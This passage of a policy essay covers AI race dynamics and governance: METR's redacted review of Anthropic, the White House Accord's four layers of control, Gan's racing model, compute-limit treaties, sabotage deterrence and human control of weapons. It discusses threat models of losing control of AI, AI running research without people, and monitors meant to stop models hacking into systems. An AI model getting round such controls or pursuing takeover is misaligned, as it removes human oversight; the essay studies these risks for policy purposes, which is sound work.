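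METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk and say which of them rested on redacted material.

That is a reasonable aim in a race, but it means that outsiders have to trust METR's judgement. It need not prevent pacing, though, because a rival deciding whether to hold back needs to know whether Anthropic is keeping to a limit, but not how Anthropic trains its models. An evaluator could confirm the limit while redacting the methods, provided the company had no right to redact that conclusion.

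The companies also have not settled who should pay for independent evaluation. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. It also admits that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation and no standard for what evaluators should see or how they should report. A law requiring audits would first have to set such standards. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) makes a similar criticism of OpenAI's blueprint, saying that its audits and risk evaluations depend on prerequisites it does not state.

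### The White House Accord

The widest commitment so far is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. It runs to two pages, one of them for signatures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that each company should set up:

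- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they are aligned, during both training and deployment, and that stop them from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways
- an internal team that checks whether these controls work and whether the company fixes the problems they reveal
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company acts

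The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord allows that, over time, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", but it sets no penalties, does not require the companies to publish the audit results, and does not limit how fast they develop AI. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves.

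The accord may still have had some effect. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI presented its embedded assessments as a way to meet its commitments under the accord. But a company would face only embarrassment for ignoring the accord, and could still race while fully complying with it.

### How much an accord without a speed limit can do

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to quantify this with a model in which three developers divide their computing power between customers, safety research and research into more capable AI. The model covers a "takeoff period", which begins with AI that automates machine learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any developer destroys the value of all three. Arriving earlier improves a developer's chance of winning a commercial prize, and a year's head start over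 two rivals that are level with each other raises it from a third to 55%.

Delay helps because safety knowledge builds up over time, so developers reach each dangerous level of capability better prepared. A developer accepts another month of delay if this lowers the total hazard by more than a certain amount, which Gan calls its hurdle. If one rule sets the same pace for everyone, the hurdle is r, the rate at which the industry discounts future profits. For a developer in a race, it is

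N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

where N is the number of developers, κ (kappa) is how strongly a head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything at stake. The first term is larger than r because each developer counts the danger to itself but ignores the danger to the others. The second is the lure of taking the prize from a rival. With three developers, r at 0.25% a month, κ at 7.5% and π at one half, the terms come to 0.75% and 7.5%. A racing developer's hurdle is therefore about 8.3% a month, 33 times as high as under a common rule.

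| Scenario | Share of computing power for research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| All three race | 50% | 75% |
| One slows to the pace of the common rule | 0.06% for that one, 35% for the others | 57% |
| All race, but spend 25% on safety instead of 5% | 75% | 54% |
| Common rule that may delay arrival by at most a year | 7.7% | 47% |
| Common rule with no such limit | 0.06% | 6% |

Gan applies the third scenario to the accord. If the accord's audits led every developer to spend five times as much on safety, the danger would fall, but each developer would also put more into research because speed would be less dangerous. The audits would reduce the danger by less than a third as much as the unlimited common rule does, and restraint by a single developer would reduce it by 27% as much. A common rule lengthens the takeoff period from 18 months to 69.

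The size of these effects depends heavily on the inputs. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan chose κ so that racing developers would spend half their computing power on research. If the danger at full speed is 25% instead, a common rule reduces it to about 4%, and a racing developer's hurdle is only 7 times as high. If the danger is below about 12%, no value of κ can account for a race at that speed.

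The calculation also measures only part of the conflict between private and public interests, because Gan's common rule serves the three developers' joint profits and ignores everyone else. Counting the harm a catastrophe would do to other people would favour an even slower pace, while counting the benefits of new AI to customers would favour a faster one. The rule that cuts the danger to 6% also nearly halts research, and Amodei rejects a halt. His proposals are closer to the rule with a one-year limit, which leaves a 47% chance of catastrophe in this scenario.

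### Why companies may not be free to agree

Even if pacing together would benefit the developers, they may be unable to arrange it without a law, because courts applying competition law are suspicious of agreements between rivals. If two companies that could release better models in the autumn agreed to wait until spring, their customers would go without the improvement for six months, and neither company would have to fear losing customers to the other. To a court, this could look much like an agreement to keep a better product off the market, whatever the companies said about safety.

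US antitrust law leaves developers some room to cooperate. Gan cites Department of Justice guidance under which the authorities judge qualifying research ventures and standard-setting by a "rule of reason", weighing their effects instead of condemning them automatically. Standards for safety tests might pass more easily than a joint limit on research, and either would be easier to defend than an agreement on prices. Even the accord's regular meetings may raise competition concerns, although its commitments do not cover speed. This uncertainty could deter a company, because it would have to risk a lawsuit to learn whether an agreement was legal.

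A law that requires each company separately to wait avoids the problem, since the companies make no agreement with each other. In Gan's model, every developer would also gain by breaking a voluntary agreement on speed. The law solves this second problem too, while permission to cooperate would not.

Competition policy can also conflict with safety. Regulators usually welcome more rivals, but in Gan's model the chance of catastrophe rises from 53% with two racing developers to 75% with three and 81% with four. A common rule would let a country keep several competitors without accepting all of that extra risk.

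### Why liability may not be enough

Another way to restrain companies is to make them pay for the harm they cause. This can work well for ordinary accidents. The firm in the earlier example would keep its human check if it had to pay for all the damage. Liability works less well for catastrophes, because a company cannot pay more than it owns.

Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion runs a 1% risk of a disaster that would cost the world $50 trillion. The expected harm is $500 billion, but the developer can lose no more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is $10 billion. It would have no financial reason to spend $20 billion on removing the risk, even though this would prevent 25 times as much expected harm. An AI takeover might also leave no courts in which to sue the developer.

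Amodei wants both regulation and liability, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes and endorses. Companies could still be sued for harm they caused by failing to take reasonable care, even if they had obeyed the new law. Amodei also wants federal rules to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, which would limit the damage if Congress passed a weak law.

### Who would write the rules

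David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term means that an industry shapes regulation for its own benefit, often by supporting rules that smaller competitors cannot afford. If audits cost $100 million a year, a company with $100 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of its revenue on audits, while one with $1 billion would spend 10%.

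A pacing rule could also preserve the current ranking of developers, since none could overtake another if all advanced at the same limited speed. Amodei leads one of the top companies, so this objection deserves an answer even if his concern is sincere.

Legislators could partly address this concern by applying the costly duties only to the most capable models, which would spare small companies until they reached the frontier. They could also tie the waiting period to a level of capability, so that followers could catch up while the leader waited. Neither design requires anyone to trust Amodei. Capture can also happen without a law. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reports complaints from smaller developers about a voluntary framework that the White House discussed with the largest AI companies in August and did not publish. A public law would at least let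 smaller developers see the rules and object to them.

The media scholar Dave Karpf, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but objects to letting the leading firm design the remedy. He expects Amodei's proposals to change whenever they get in Anthropic's way. The company's decision to drop its promise to pause unilaterally lends some support to this prediction.

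Karpf mainly objects to the comparison with banking. Supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff, but they are there because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He also asks who will pay the evaluators. If they earn a fifth of what the engineers beside them earn, many will eventually apply for engineering jobs, but if the company matches the engineers' pay, they will depend on the company they are judging. He thinks the result would resemble Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company whose fraud the accounting firm failed to stop.

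The voluntary schemes address some of these points. Transluce takes no money from OpenAI, whose protocols include disclosure of conflicts of interest and cool-off periods, and METR was willing to question Anthropic's view of its own threshold. But in each case the company chose its evaluators and agreed the terms with them, and no law prevents it from ending the arrangement. Amodei wants governments to make embedded evaluators compulsory, which would address Karpf's point about force. This requirement would address the point about money only if someone other than the developer paid, such as a regulator that charged all developers a levy and assigned the evaluators.

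Karpf cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who argues that the agency could already do much more to hold AI companies responsible for harmful products. The agency would not have to wait for Congress, though it would mostly be punishing harm after it occurs. The current administration seems unlikely to go much further by choice. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

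### The cost of waiting

A delay also postpones whatever good AI can do. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom takes the standpoint of people alive today and compares building superintelligence to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die. He argues that because everyone now alive will eventually die, a considerable risk can be worth taking, and that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, also feels the harm of delay.

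About 60 million of the world's roughly 8 billion people die each year. If superintelligence could immediately prevent all of these deaths, delaying it by a year would mean 60 million deaths that it could have prevented. A delay that lowered the chance of a catastrophe that killed everyone by one percentage point would save 80 million lives on average. By this rough calculation, another year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers that chance by more than 0.75 percentage points, or by more than about 0.4 points if AI could prevent only half of the deaths. Counting future generations would justify a longer wait.

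The objection therefore applies mainly to delays that add little safety. It is weaker against the wait Amodei proposes, when a developer has a powerful new model to study. Bostrom himself finds that the best course is often to move quickly towards advanced AI and then pause briefly before deploying it fully. He and Amodei disagree less about whether to slow down than the objection might suggest, although nobody can yet measure how much safety a month of waiting would add.

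### Developers the rule does not reach

A national law leaves foreign developers free to continue. If they are six months behind and domestic developers wait 90 days after each of two generations of models, the lead disappears, unless the foreign developers relied on copying the leaders' work and so slow down too. Amodei argues that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions, and that it has other ways to hold China back, such as limiting chip sales. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, similarly recommends stronger controls on chipmaking equipment, to lengthen the American lead and allow more time to manage automated AI research.

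Anyone can download and run a model with open weights. A government can make a company withdraw a model that runs on the company's own computers, but it cannot recall one that thousands of people have copied, so any testing of open-weight models has to come before release. A domestic law could require that of domestic developers, but people could still download an untested model from abroad.

Openness might also slow a race, in theory. Gan considers developers that immediately share every discovery about capabilities. None can get ahead, and each one's research moves them all closer to the same danger, so they choose the slow pace of the common rule without anyone enforcing it. Releasing a model months after training it is much less open, because the developer has already had a head start. Publishing discoveries would also make them available to foreign developers, who are not in Gan's model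 and would have no duty to slow down.

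## Agreements and deterrence between rival states

A complete pause in one country would not stop the international race. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, another developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. Governments have the same problem as competing companies, but no higher authority can pass a law that covers them all. Some people conclude that the United States should try to win the race.

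### The case for racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) set out this view in *Against racing to AGI* before arguing against it. The view rests on four assumptions: AGI is feasible soon, whoever controls it first will be able to dominate everyone else, a country's security depends on who that is, and a rival is racing or will race.

If an authoritarian state won the AI race, it might be able to make totalitarian rule permanent, because no outside power could resist it. People who fear this can support racing even if they think it is unsafe, because they think losing would be worse.

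They can also argue that a lead leaves time for safety work. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose 2024 essays *Situational Awareness* reportedly influenced policymakers in Washington, wrote that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". In his view, the United States could give up part of its lead to do extra alignment work at the most dangerous stage, and negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. This fits the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which a leader can take more safety precautions when its lead is larger.

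Defenders of racing add that people would get the benefits of aligned AGI sooner. They also argue that slowing down does little for safety, because safety researchers need powerful models to study and to use in their work.

### The replies

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that coming first would be enough to dominate a rival. If we number the levels of AI capability, a country at level 30 might overpower one at level 15 but not one at level 29. A wide lead would also be hard to keep, because rivals could steal the leader's models. AI companies generally reach level 2 or 3 on a five-level security scale, and only level 5 would reliably keep out the best-resourced states.

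This reply is weaker if recursive self-improvement is very fast, since a small lead could then become a large one before a rival could steal anything. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that such rapid progress would also make people more likely to lose control of the AI, in which case no country would dominate. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that an American monopoly could empower a dictator in the United States.

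Racing could also start a war. A country that expects its rival to gain a decisive advantage has a reason to strike first. AI might help one side find the other's submarines and mobile missile launchers, which would make nuclear retaliation less certain. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could prevent this. But even an unfounded fear of losing its weapons could make a government quicker to use them in a crisis.

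Rendall and colleagues find it unclear how Aschenbrenner's plan for using an American lead in AI to improve safety would work. The United States would have to reach superintelligence without provoking a Chinese attack, then either intimidate China into accepting its safety rules or overthrow the Chinese government without causing unacceptable harm. It would also have to want to use its lead for safety, and they see little sign that the Trump administration cares whether superintelligence is aligned.

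Racing can also shrink the lead that is supposed to leave time for safety work. Suppose the United States is 12 months ahead, and its decision to race makes China race too. If both countries double their speed, China can close the same gap in capability in six months, so the United States has half as long to stop and work on safety. The United States could avoid this by speeding up more than China does, for instance by limiting chip sales, but its policy has been inconsistent. Rendall and colleagues point out that the United States has allowed Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

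Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum similarly argue that if racing makes developers replace their models twice as fast, safety researchers have half as long to learn from each generation before a more dangerous one arrives. Researchers' need for powerful models is therefore a reason to build them, but not to replace them quickly. Alignment research also does little to prevent a war or stop a dictator from misusing aligned AI. Preventing these dangers requires laws and agreements, which take time to negotiate however good the AI is.

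It is also doubtful that China is racing. Rendall and colleagues quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that this story is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Some Chinese companies do aim to build superintelligence. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a roadmap towards it with more than $53 billion in investment. Alibaba's plan is not national policy, but public evidence cannot rule out a secret state project.

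Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum leave open whether a country should race if its rival is certain to race regardless of what the country does. They think no rival is that certain to race, and that a country that races makes its rival more likely to do so. This is a good answer to someone who treats the race as inevitable, but it is less reassuring to a government that cannot see what its rival is doing.

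### When self-interest favours a moratorium

Critics of a moratorium on superintelligence often say that each country would gain by breaking it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, May 2026) uses a model to argue that this depends on how bad a catastrophe would be. The paper is not independent of the arguments above, since Dung is also one of its authors. Two of the other authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which organised a public call to prohibit superintelligence until it is safe.

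In the model, a front-runner and a laggard each choose once whether to race or pause. Five quantities determine what they should do:

- Δ (delta) is the front-runner's lead in capability.
- σ (sigma) is the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. The larger it is, the less a lead matters.
- W is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 1 − W, so if W is 1 the loser gets nothing.
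- C is the cost of an uncontrolled superintelligence, which both countries bear. If C is 2, a catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe win is good.
- s is the chance that the winner's AI is safe. It is 1 if the winner paused and 0.85 if it raced.

If both countries choose the same policy, the front-runner wins with probability P = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). A country that races while the other pauses improves its odds of winning by a factor of e^B, where B = (1 − s)/σ. The front-runner does better by pausing if C is at least

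against a rival that pauses: W/(1 − s) × (1 − e^(−B)) × (1 − P) − 1

against a rival that races: s × W/(1 − s) × (e^B − 1) × (1 − P) − 1

Suppose σ is 0.1 and the front-runner's lead gives it a 70% chance of winning when both choose the same policy. The two thresholds are then about 1.55 × W − 1 and 5.92 × W − 1. The table shows what each combination of choices is worth to the front-runner if C is 1.

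| Choices | Small winner's advantage (W = 0.2) | Large winner's advantage (W = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.94 | 0.70 |
| Front-runner races, laggard pauses | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Front-runner pauses, laggard races | 0.69 | 0.24 |
| Both race | 0.65 | 0.45 |

The front-runner should pause whatever the laggard does if its advantage is small, but copy the laggard if its advantage is large. With a large advantage, it would pause while the laggard races only if C were above about 4.9.

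The laggard has more to gain from racing because it would probably lose otherwise. If W is 1, it races against a paused front-runner unless C is at least 2.6. At a C of 1, both sides race. If C stays at 1 but W is 0.2, the laggard pauses when the front-runner does, and the moratorium is stable. It remains stable as long as W is no more than about 0.55, so an agreement to share the benefits of superintelligence could lower W enough to make the moratorium stable even if neither side became more afraid of a catastrophe.

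A higher C can also make it stable. If W is 1 and C is between 2.6 and 4.9, the game is a stag hunt, in which each country should do what it expects the other to do. If C is above 4.9, both should pause.

A larger lead does not always help. If the front-runner has a 90% chance of winning and C is 2, it should pause even if the laggard races. But the laggard should then race, which raises its chance of winning from 10% to 33%. Roussel and colleagues call this situation "subversion".

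In one important respect, the model makes a moratorium more attractive than it would be in real politics. A country that pauses can still win the race, so "pausing" is closer to slow, perfectly safe development than to a ban. If a treaty prevented everyone from building superintelligence, the front-runner would give up its 70% chance of a safe win. But the countries in the model choose only once, so neither can respond if it catches the other cheating.

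Leaders would also act on the danger they perceive, which may differ from the actual danger. Roussel and colleagues argue that perceived danger is rising. They cite a 2023 open letter with more than 30,000 signatures, a poll in which 61% of Americans said AI threatens humanity, and the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries expressed concern about catastrophic risks. This is better evidence of what experts and the public think than of what the leaders who would have to agree to a moratorium think.

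### Three ways to restrain a rival

States could try to restrain each other with a limit on AI training, a threat of sabotage, or a rule that people must stay in control of weapons. Each requires a different kind of information about the rival.

| Design | What rivals must observe | How cheating would show | What could cause escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on training | Where AI chips are, what they are doing and what researchers are working on | Missing chips, unexplained electricity use, whistleblowers | Suspicion of a secret project, or a country that openly leaves the agreement |
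| Threat of sabotage | Whether AI is running a rival's AI research | Concealment, or heavy new defences around data centres | An attack based on a mistake, or a project that only missiles can stop |
| Human control of weapons | Whether people really make the decisions | Decisions too fast for a person, or an attack that nobody ordered | An accident that looks like an attack |

### A verified limit on training

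Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that considers superintelligence likely to be disastrous if anyone builds it with current methods. They propose a coalition led by the United States and China, and have drafted a full treaty. It measures the size of a training run by the number of arithmetic operations the chips perform:

- Countries may not train a model with more than 10^24 operations.
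- Between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, developers need approval and inspectors monitor the training.
- Below 10^22 operations, there are no restrictions.

These limits are strict. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in early 2025, took about four times as many operations as the treaty would allow. People could still use existing models, though.

Inspectors could check these limits because large training runs need thousands of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. At half their top speed, 16 H100s would need about two weeks to perform 10^22 operations and about four years for 10^24. Anyone secretly trying to reach the upper limit in a month would have to hide nearly 800 H100s.

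At 2025 prices, that many chips would cost about $24 million, a small sum for a state. The treaty therefore depends on finding existing chips as well as tracking new ones. Scher and colleagues reject voluntary registration because the United States and China would each assume the other was hiding chips. They expect intelligence agencies to search for chips using sales records, electricity use, inspections and whistleblowers.

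A limit on operations also weakens as methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a run of 10^24 operations four years from now would achieve what takes about 80 times as many today. The treaty therefore also bans research that would advance AI towards superintelligence or make the limits harder to verify.

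That ban would be harder to check, since a researcher can work out a new method without a data centre. Scher and colleagues expect that inspectors could interview people with the necessary skills because there are so few of them, probably thousands or tens of thousands. Inspectors would also look for unfamiliar methods in the training runs that the treaty allows.

Scher and colleagues designed the treaty to take effect before AI could substantially automate AI research, and it may already be too late for that. They published the proposal in November 2025, before Claude led a substantial share of Anthropic's research. They warn that if AI systems capable of such automation already exist, governments would also have to control how people use them, which requires more invasive inspections.

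Sanctions would be the usual response to a violation, but coalition members could go as far as disrupting a dangerous project. A country that openly left the treaty would still have its chips and might advance quickly, leaving others little time to negotiate. Destroying all the chips and the factories that make them would give others perhaps a decade or more, but would also end the permitted uses of AI. Scher and colleagues admit that their proposal gives up the American lead, could help authoritarian governments in some ways, and lacks the political support it needs.

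### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

The second design needs less trust. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They expect powerful states to sabotage any rival project that might give its owner total dominance. If every state knows this, each has a reason not to start such a project. A state would begin with covert sabotage, then move to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb data centres.

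The threat has to apply to something that rivals can recognise in time. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), the main red line is AI research that runs without people. The key assumption, according to David Abecassis in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), is that states can detect dangerous progress and stop it before it leads to superintelligence. Abecassis argues that the last stage might take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that it would take months or years in most projections, and that better monitoring would let states draw earlier red lines.

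Spies can find a large data centre, but they may struggle to tell whether people or AI systems are directing the research inside it. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a state which builds heavy defences around its project and refuses to negotiate would reveal its intentions. But a responsible developer also needs strong defences, to keep criminals and terrorists from stealing its models. A rival could mistake those defences for preparation to race.

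Researchers at RAND object that the threat of sabotage might not deter anyone, because a state that gives in loses its project anyway. For example, suppose a project costs 10, success is worth 100 and sabotage works 80% of the time. Continuing is worth 20 − 10 = 10 on average, while stopping is worth nothing. The state stops only if sabotage works more than 90% of the time or if it also faces some other penalty. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that even a state determined to continue would have to spend heavily on defence, which would slow it down, and would face stronger measures if it ignored the first ones.

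Those stronger measures are also the main danger. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), deterrence is stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work and can sabotage it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that as AI improves cyber defence, covert sabotage may stop working, leaving missiles as the only option. A state might then bomb a data centre because it wrongly believed that its rival was training a dangerous model there. Israel and the United States have sabotaged Iran's nuclear program, but Iran, unlike China and the United States, had no nuclear weapons with which to respond.

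Hendrycks and Khoja say that much of this danger comes from the race itself and would exist without their proposal. That reply is fair if the alternative to their proposal is an uncontrolled race, but weaker if the alternative is a verified agreement. They see deterrence as a way to reach such an agreement, because states that already fear sabotage would have a reason to accept inspections. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also think deterrence could give states more time to cooperate, though it could create enough hostility to prevent cooperation. They expect deterrence to work only temporarily, since better methods may eventually let developers do without large data centres.

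### People in control of weapons

The third design restricts how armies use AI but not its development. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) suggest that each country should insist that its adversaries keep people in control of their weapons. A government can want this even if it distrusts the enemy's officers, as long as it prefers them to a machine that pursues military objectives without compassion.

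Their example is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty in September 1983 when a satellite warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Procedure required him to alert his superiors, but he judged the report a false alarm, and his ability to disobey made the United States safer that night. Sunlight on clouds had triggered the alert.

The rule would also slow gradual disempowerment in the armed forces, where commanders have strong reasons to replace people with faster machines. But those same reasons make the rule tempting to break. If one side's AI can respond in two seconds and the other side waits two minutes for an officer's approval, the slower side may lose its weapons before it can use them. A state will therefore keep the rule only if it is confident that its enemy does too.

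That confidence would be hard to get. Inspectors under a Cold War treaty on medium-range missiles measured the neutrons from warheads to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from the outside. Fujimoto and Benz say there is no comparable test for what an AI system will do. An inspector could watch an officer approve a strike, but the approval could be a formality, or a software update could remove that step the next day.

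Countries might discover a violation only in a crisis. If an autonomous weapon attacked by mistake, its owner would have to persuade the other side that nobody had ordered the attack. The owner might be unable to explain why it happened or promise that it would not happen again. Fujimoto and Benz therefore want governments to agree, before deploying autonomous weapons, on how they would communicate about such accidents.

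The history of arms control gives reason for both hope and caution. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on limits despite deep hostility, and Rendall and colleagues recall that the Americans even told the Soviets about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. A government could share alignment methods for the same reason, since it gains nothing if its rival loses control of an AI. But New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no formal verification system after decades of negotiation, partly because the same research serves medicine and war. AI research also has both civilian and military uses, which makes an agreement on it harder to verify.

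### Where diplomacy stands

The United States and China have discussed AI more than they have agreed in writing. After a summit in September 2026, the US announced a dialogue with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The channel could help in the kind of accident that worries Fujimoto and Benz, but it does not limit what either country builds or let either side check what the other reports.

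Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November, and their governments gave different accounts of the talks. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further and said the leaders had agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released afterwards included that agreement, according to Voice of America's November report.

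Bessent's version is close to the third design, but it has no written text, so it is unclear which weapons it covers or what counts as taking part. Taking part could mean that an officer must approve each strike, or only that an officer must switch the system on. Either government could also later deny having made the promise, and the other would have no written terms to hold it to.

Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* reports that they committed to outside testing "where appropriate" and to sharing alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States and China, whose rivalry drives the AI race, did not sign, so the call does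 not bind them. Google and Meta did not sign either.

On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). No government has to meet the deadline. A year would be very little time to negotiate a system for inspecting chips, but it might be enough for the United States and China to put into writing what their leaders said in Shenzhen.

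## Keeping economies and governments dependent on people

Slowing AI development would delay gradual disempowerment but not prevent it. A firm that could save money by dropping human review today could still do so after a five-year pause. Kulveit and colleagues therefore propose protecting people's influence directly, by measuring and strengthening it and by limiting the influence of AI. They also call for research into how a whole society of people and AI systems could keep serving human interests, and admit that no one has a "concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process.

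Each remedy places a burden on someone, and a firm or state that avoids that burden may gain an advantage over those that accept it. The larger the advantage, the less likely the remedy is to last without a rule that binds everyone.

### Measuring how much influence people have

The table lists some of the indicators that Kulveit and colleagues suggest, along with changes that each would miss.

| Indicator | Possible warning sign | What it would miss |
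|---|---|---|
| Workers' share of national income | A lasting fall from about 60% | Well-paid employees who only approve what AI proposes |
| Share of major company decisions that AI mainly makes | A rise | Decisions that a manager signs without reviewing |
| Share of popular content that AI produces | A rise | AI systems that choose which human works people see |
| Complexity of new laws | A rise | Short, simple laws that leave the details to AI |
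| Effect of elections and protests on policy | A fall | Voters whose opinions AI has already shaped |

Cultural influence is the hardest to measure because culture shapes what people want. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that people may therefore not notice a cultural loss the way they would notice losing a job or a vote. Complaints, boycotts and opinion surveys might then show no sign of the loss.

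Conversations with chatbots could provide another indicator. *Who's in Charge?* studies small episodes in these conversations and suggests how they might add up. If people who work with AI produce work that departs from human values but outcompete people who work alone, important work could drift away from what people want. Counting such episodes would miss people who never use a chatbot but are affected by others' use of software, such as a tenant whose landlord lets it set the rent.

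Combining the indicators into one score would hide a lot of information. Sienicki and Sienicki use a score for human agency that runs from 0 to 1, and note that it doesn't show how influence is distributed. A score of 0.5 could mean that everyone has lost half their influence or that half the population has lost all of it. *The Human Utility Factor* (2026) warns that a welfare measure that rewards wellbeing but ignores lost agency could lead governments to choose high automation with little redistribution.

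Measurement would burden companies less than the other remedies. A company would have to record who made each major decision and on what advice, which is much less of a burden than making the decision more slowly. One country could therefore require such records without driving its companies abroad. The country would probably have to pass a law, because a company gains nothing by publishing figures that might lead to a tax or stricter rules.

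### Reserving decisions for people

Governments could also reserve certain decisions for people, or bar AI systems from owning assets. Kulveit and colleagues point out that such limits often sacrifice something valuable, and the greater the sacrifice, the stronger the incentive to get around them. They expect limits to serve mostly as "stopgaps". How long a limit lasts probably depends on who would gain by breaking it.

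| Decision reserved for people | Who bears the cost | Who gains by breaking the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Judges decide verdicts and sentences | Taxpayers, and people who wait longer for a judgment | A government that wants cheaper or more compliant courts |
| Human officials run elections and certify the results | Taxpayers | A ruling party that expects to lose |
| Police officers decide whom to arrest and when to use force | Taxpayers, and victims of crimes that AI might have prevented | A government that fears its officers will refuse orders |
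| Company directors decide on mergers and large investments | Shareholders and customers | A company whose rivals still wait for their directors |

A country can keep human judges whatever its neighbours do, because it does not lose criminal cases to foreign courts when its own are slow. The same is largely true of elections and policing. The main threat to rules that reserve these roles for people comes from the government that is supposed to follow them. A government with a majority could repeal an ordinary law, so a constitution enforced by independent courts would offer more protection. A country may find it harder to keep human control of weapons if its rivals give it up, because a slower army might lose a war.

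Company boards face much stronger competition. In the earlier example, a firm that kept its human check had to charge at least 100, while a firm without one could charge 94. A national law could require the check for every firm that sells in the country, including importers. But the country's exporters would still compete abroad with firms charging 94, so the law would eventually need an international agreement or a large group of countries with similar laws.

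### When a signature becomes a formality

A firm can also obey such a law without giving anyone a real decision. In the same example, a proper check costs the firm 10, while working without one costs it 4 in errors. If the law requires only a signature, the firm can pay an employee 1 to sign without reading. It then pays 5 in total instead of 10, saving 5 of the 6 it would have saved by breaking the law openly.

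Chin and colleagues offer a way to tell the difference. They say a person in control needs a working loop of sensing, decision-making and intervention. A judge who reviews an AI system's proposed sentences would fail on sensing if she saw only the system's summary of the evidence. If she had to review 200 cases in an eight-hour day, she would have less than two and a half minutes for each, too little to reach her own decision. If the court sent every sentence she rejected back to the same system until she approved one, she could barely intervene.

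Inspectors could test whether a judge is checking an AI system's proposals by secretly adding some with serious errors. If she approved 19 out of 20 of these, she would not be checking them properly. Her approval rate alone would not be enough to tell, because a judge who approves 99% of proposals may simply be working with a very good system.

A real review is expensive, since giving each case half an hour would take more than 12 times as many judges. But it would improve accuracy, and it would also make the state depend on the cooperation of the thousands of judges it needs to convict people. Those judges would have to understand the cases without help. Kulveit and colleagues warn that people may come to rely on more AI to review AI's decisions, and propose requiring AI systems or their outputs to be highly understandable.

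### AI representatives for citizens

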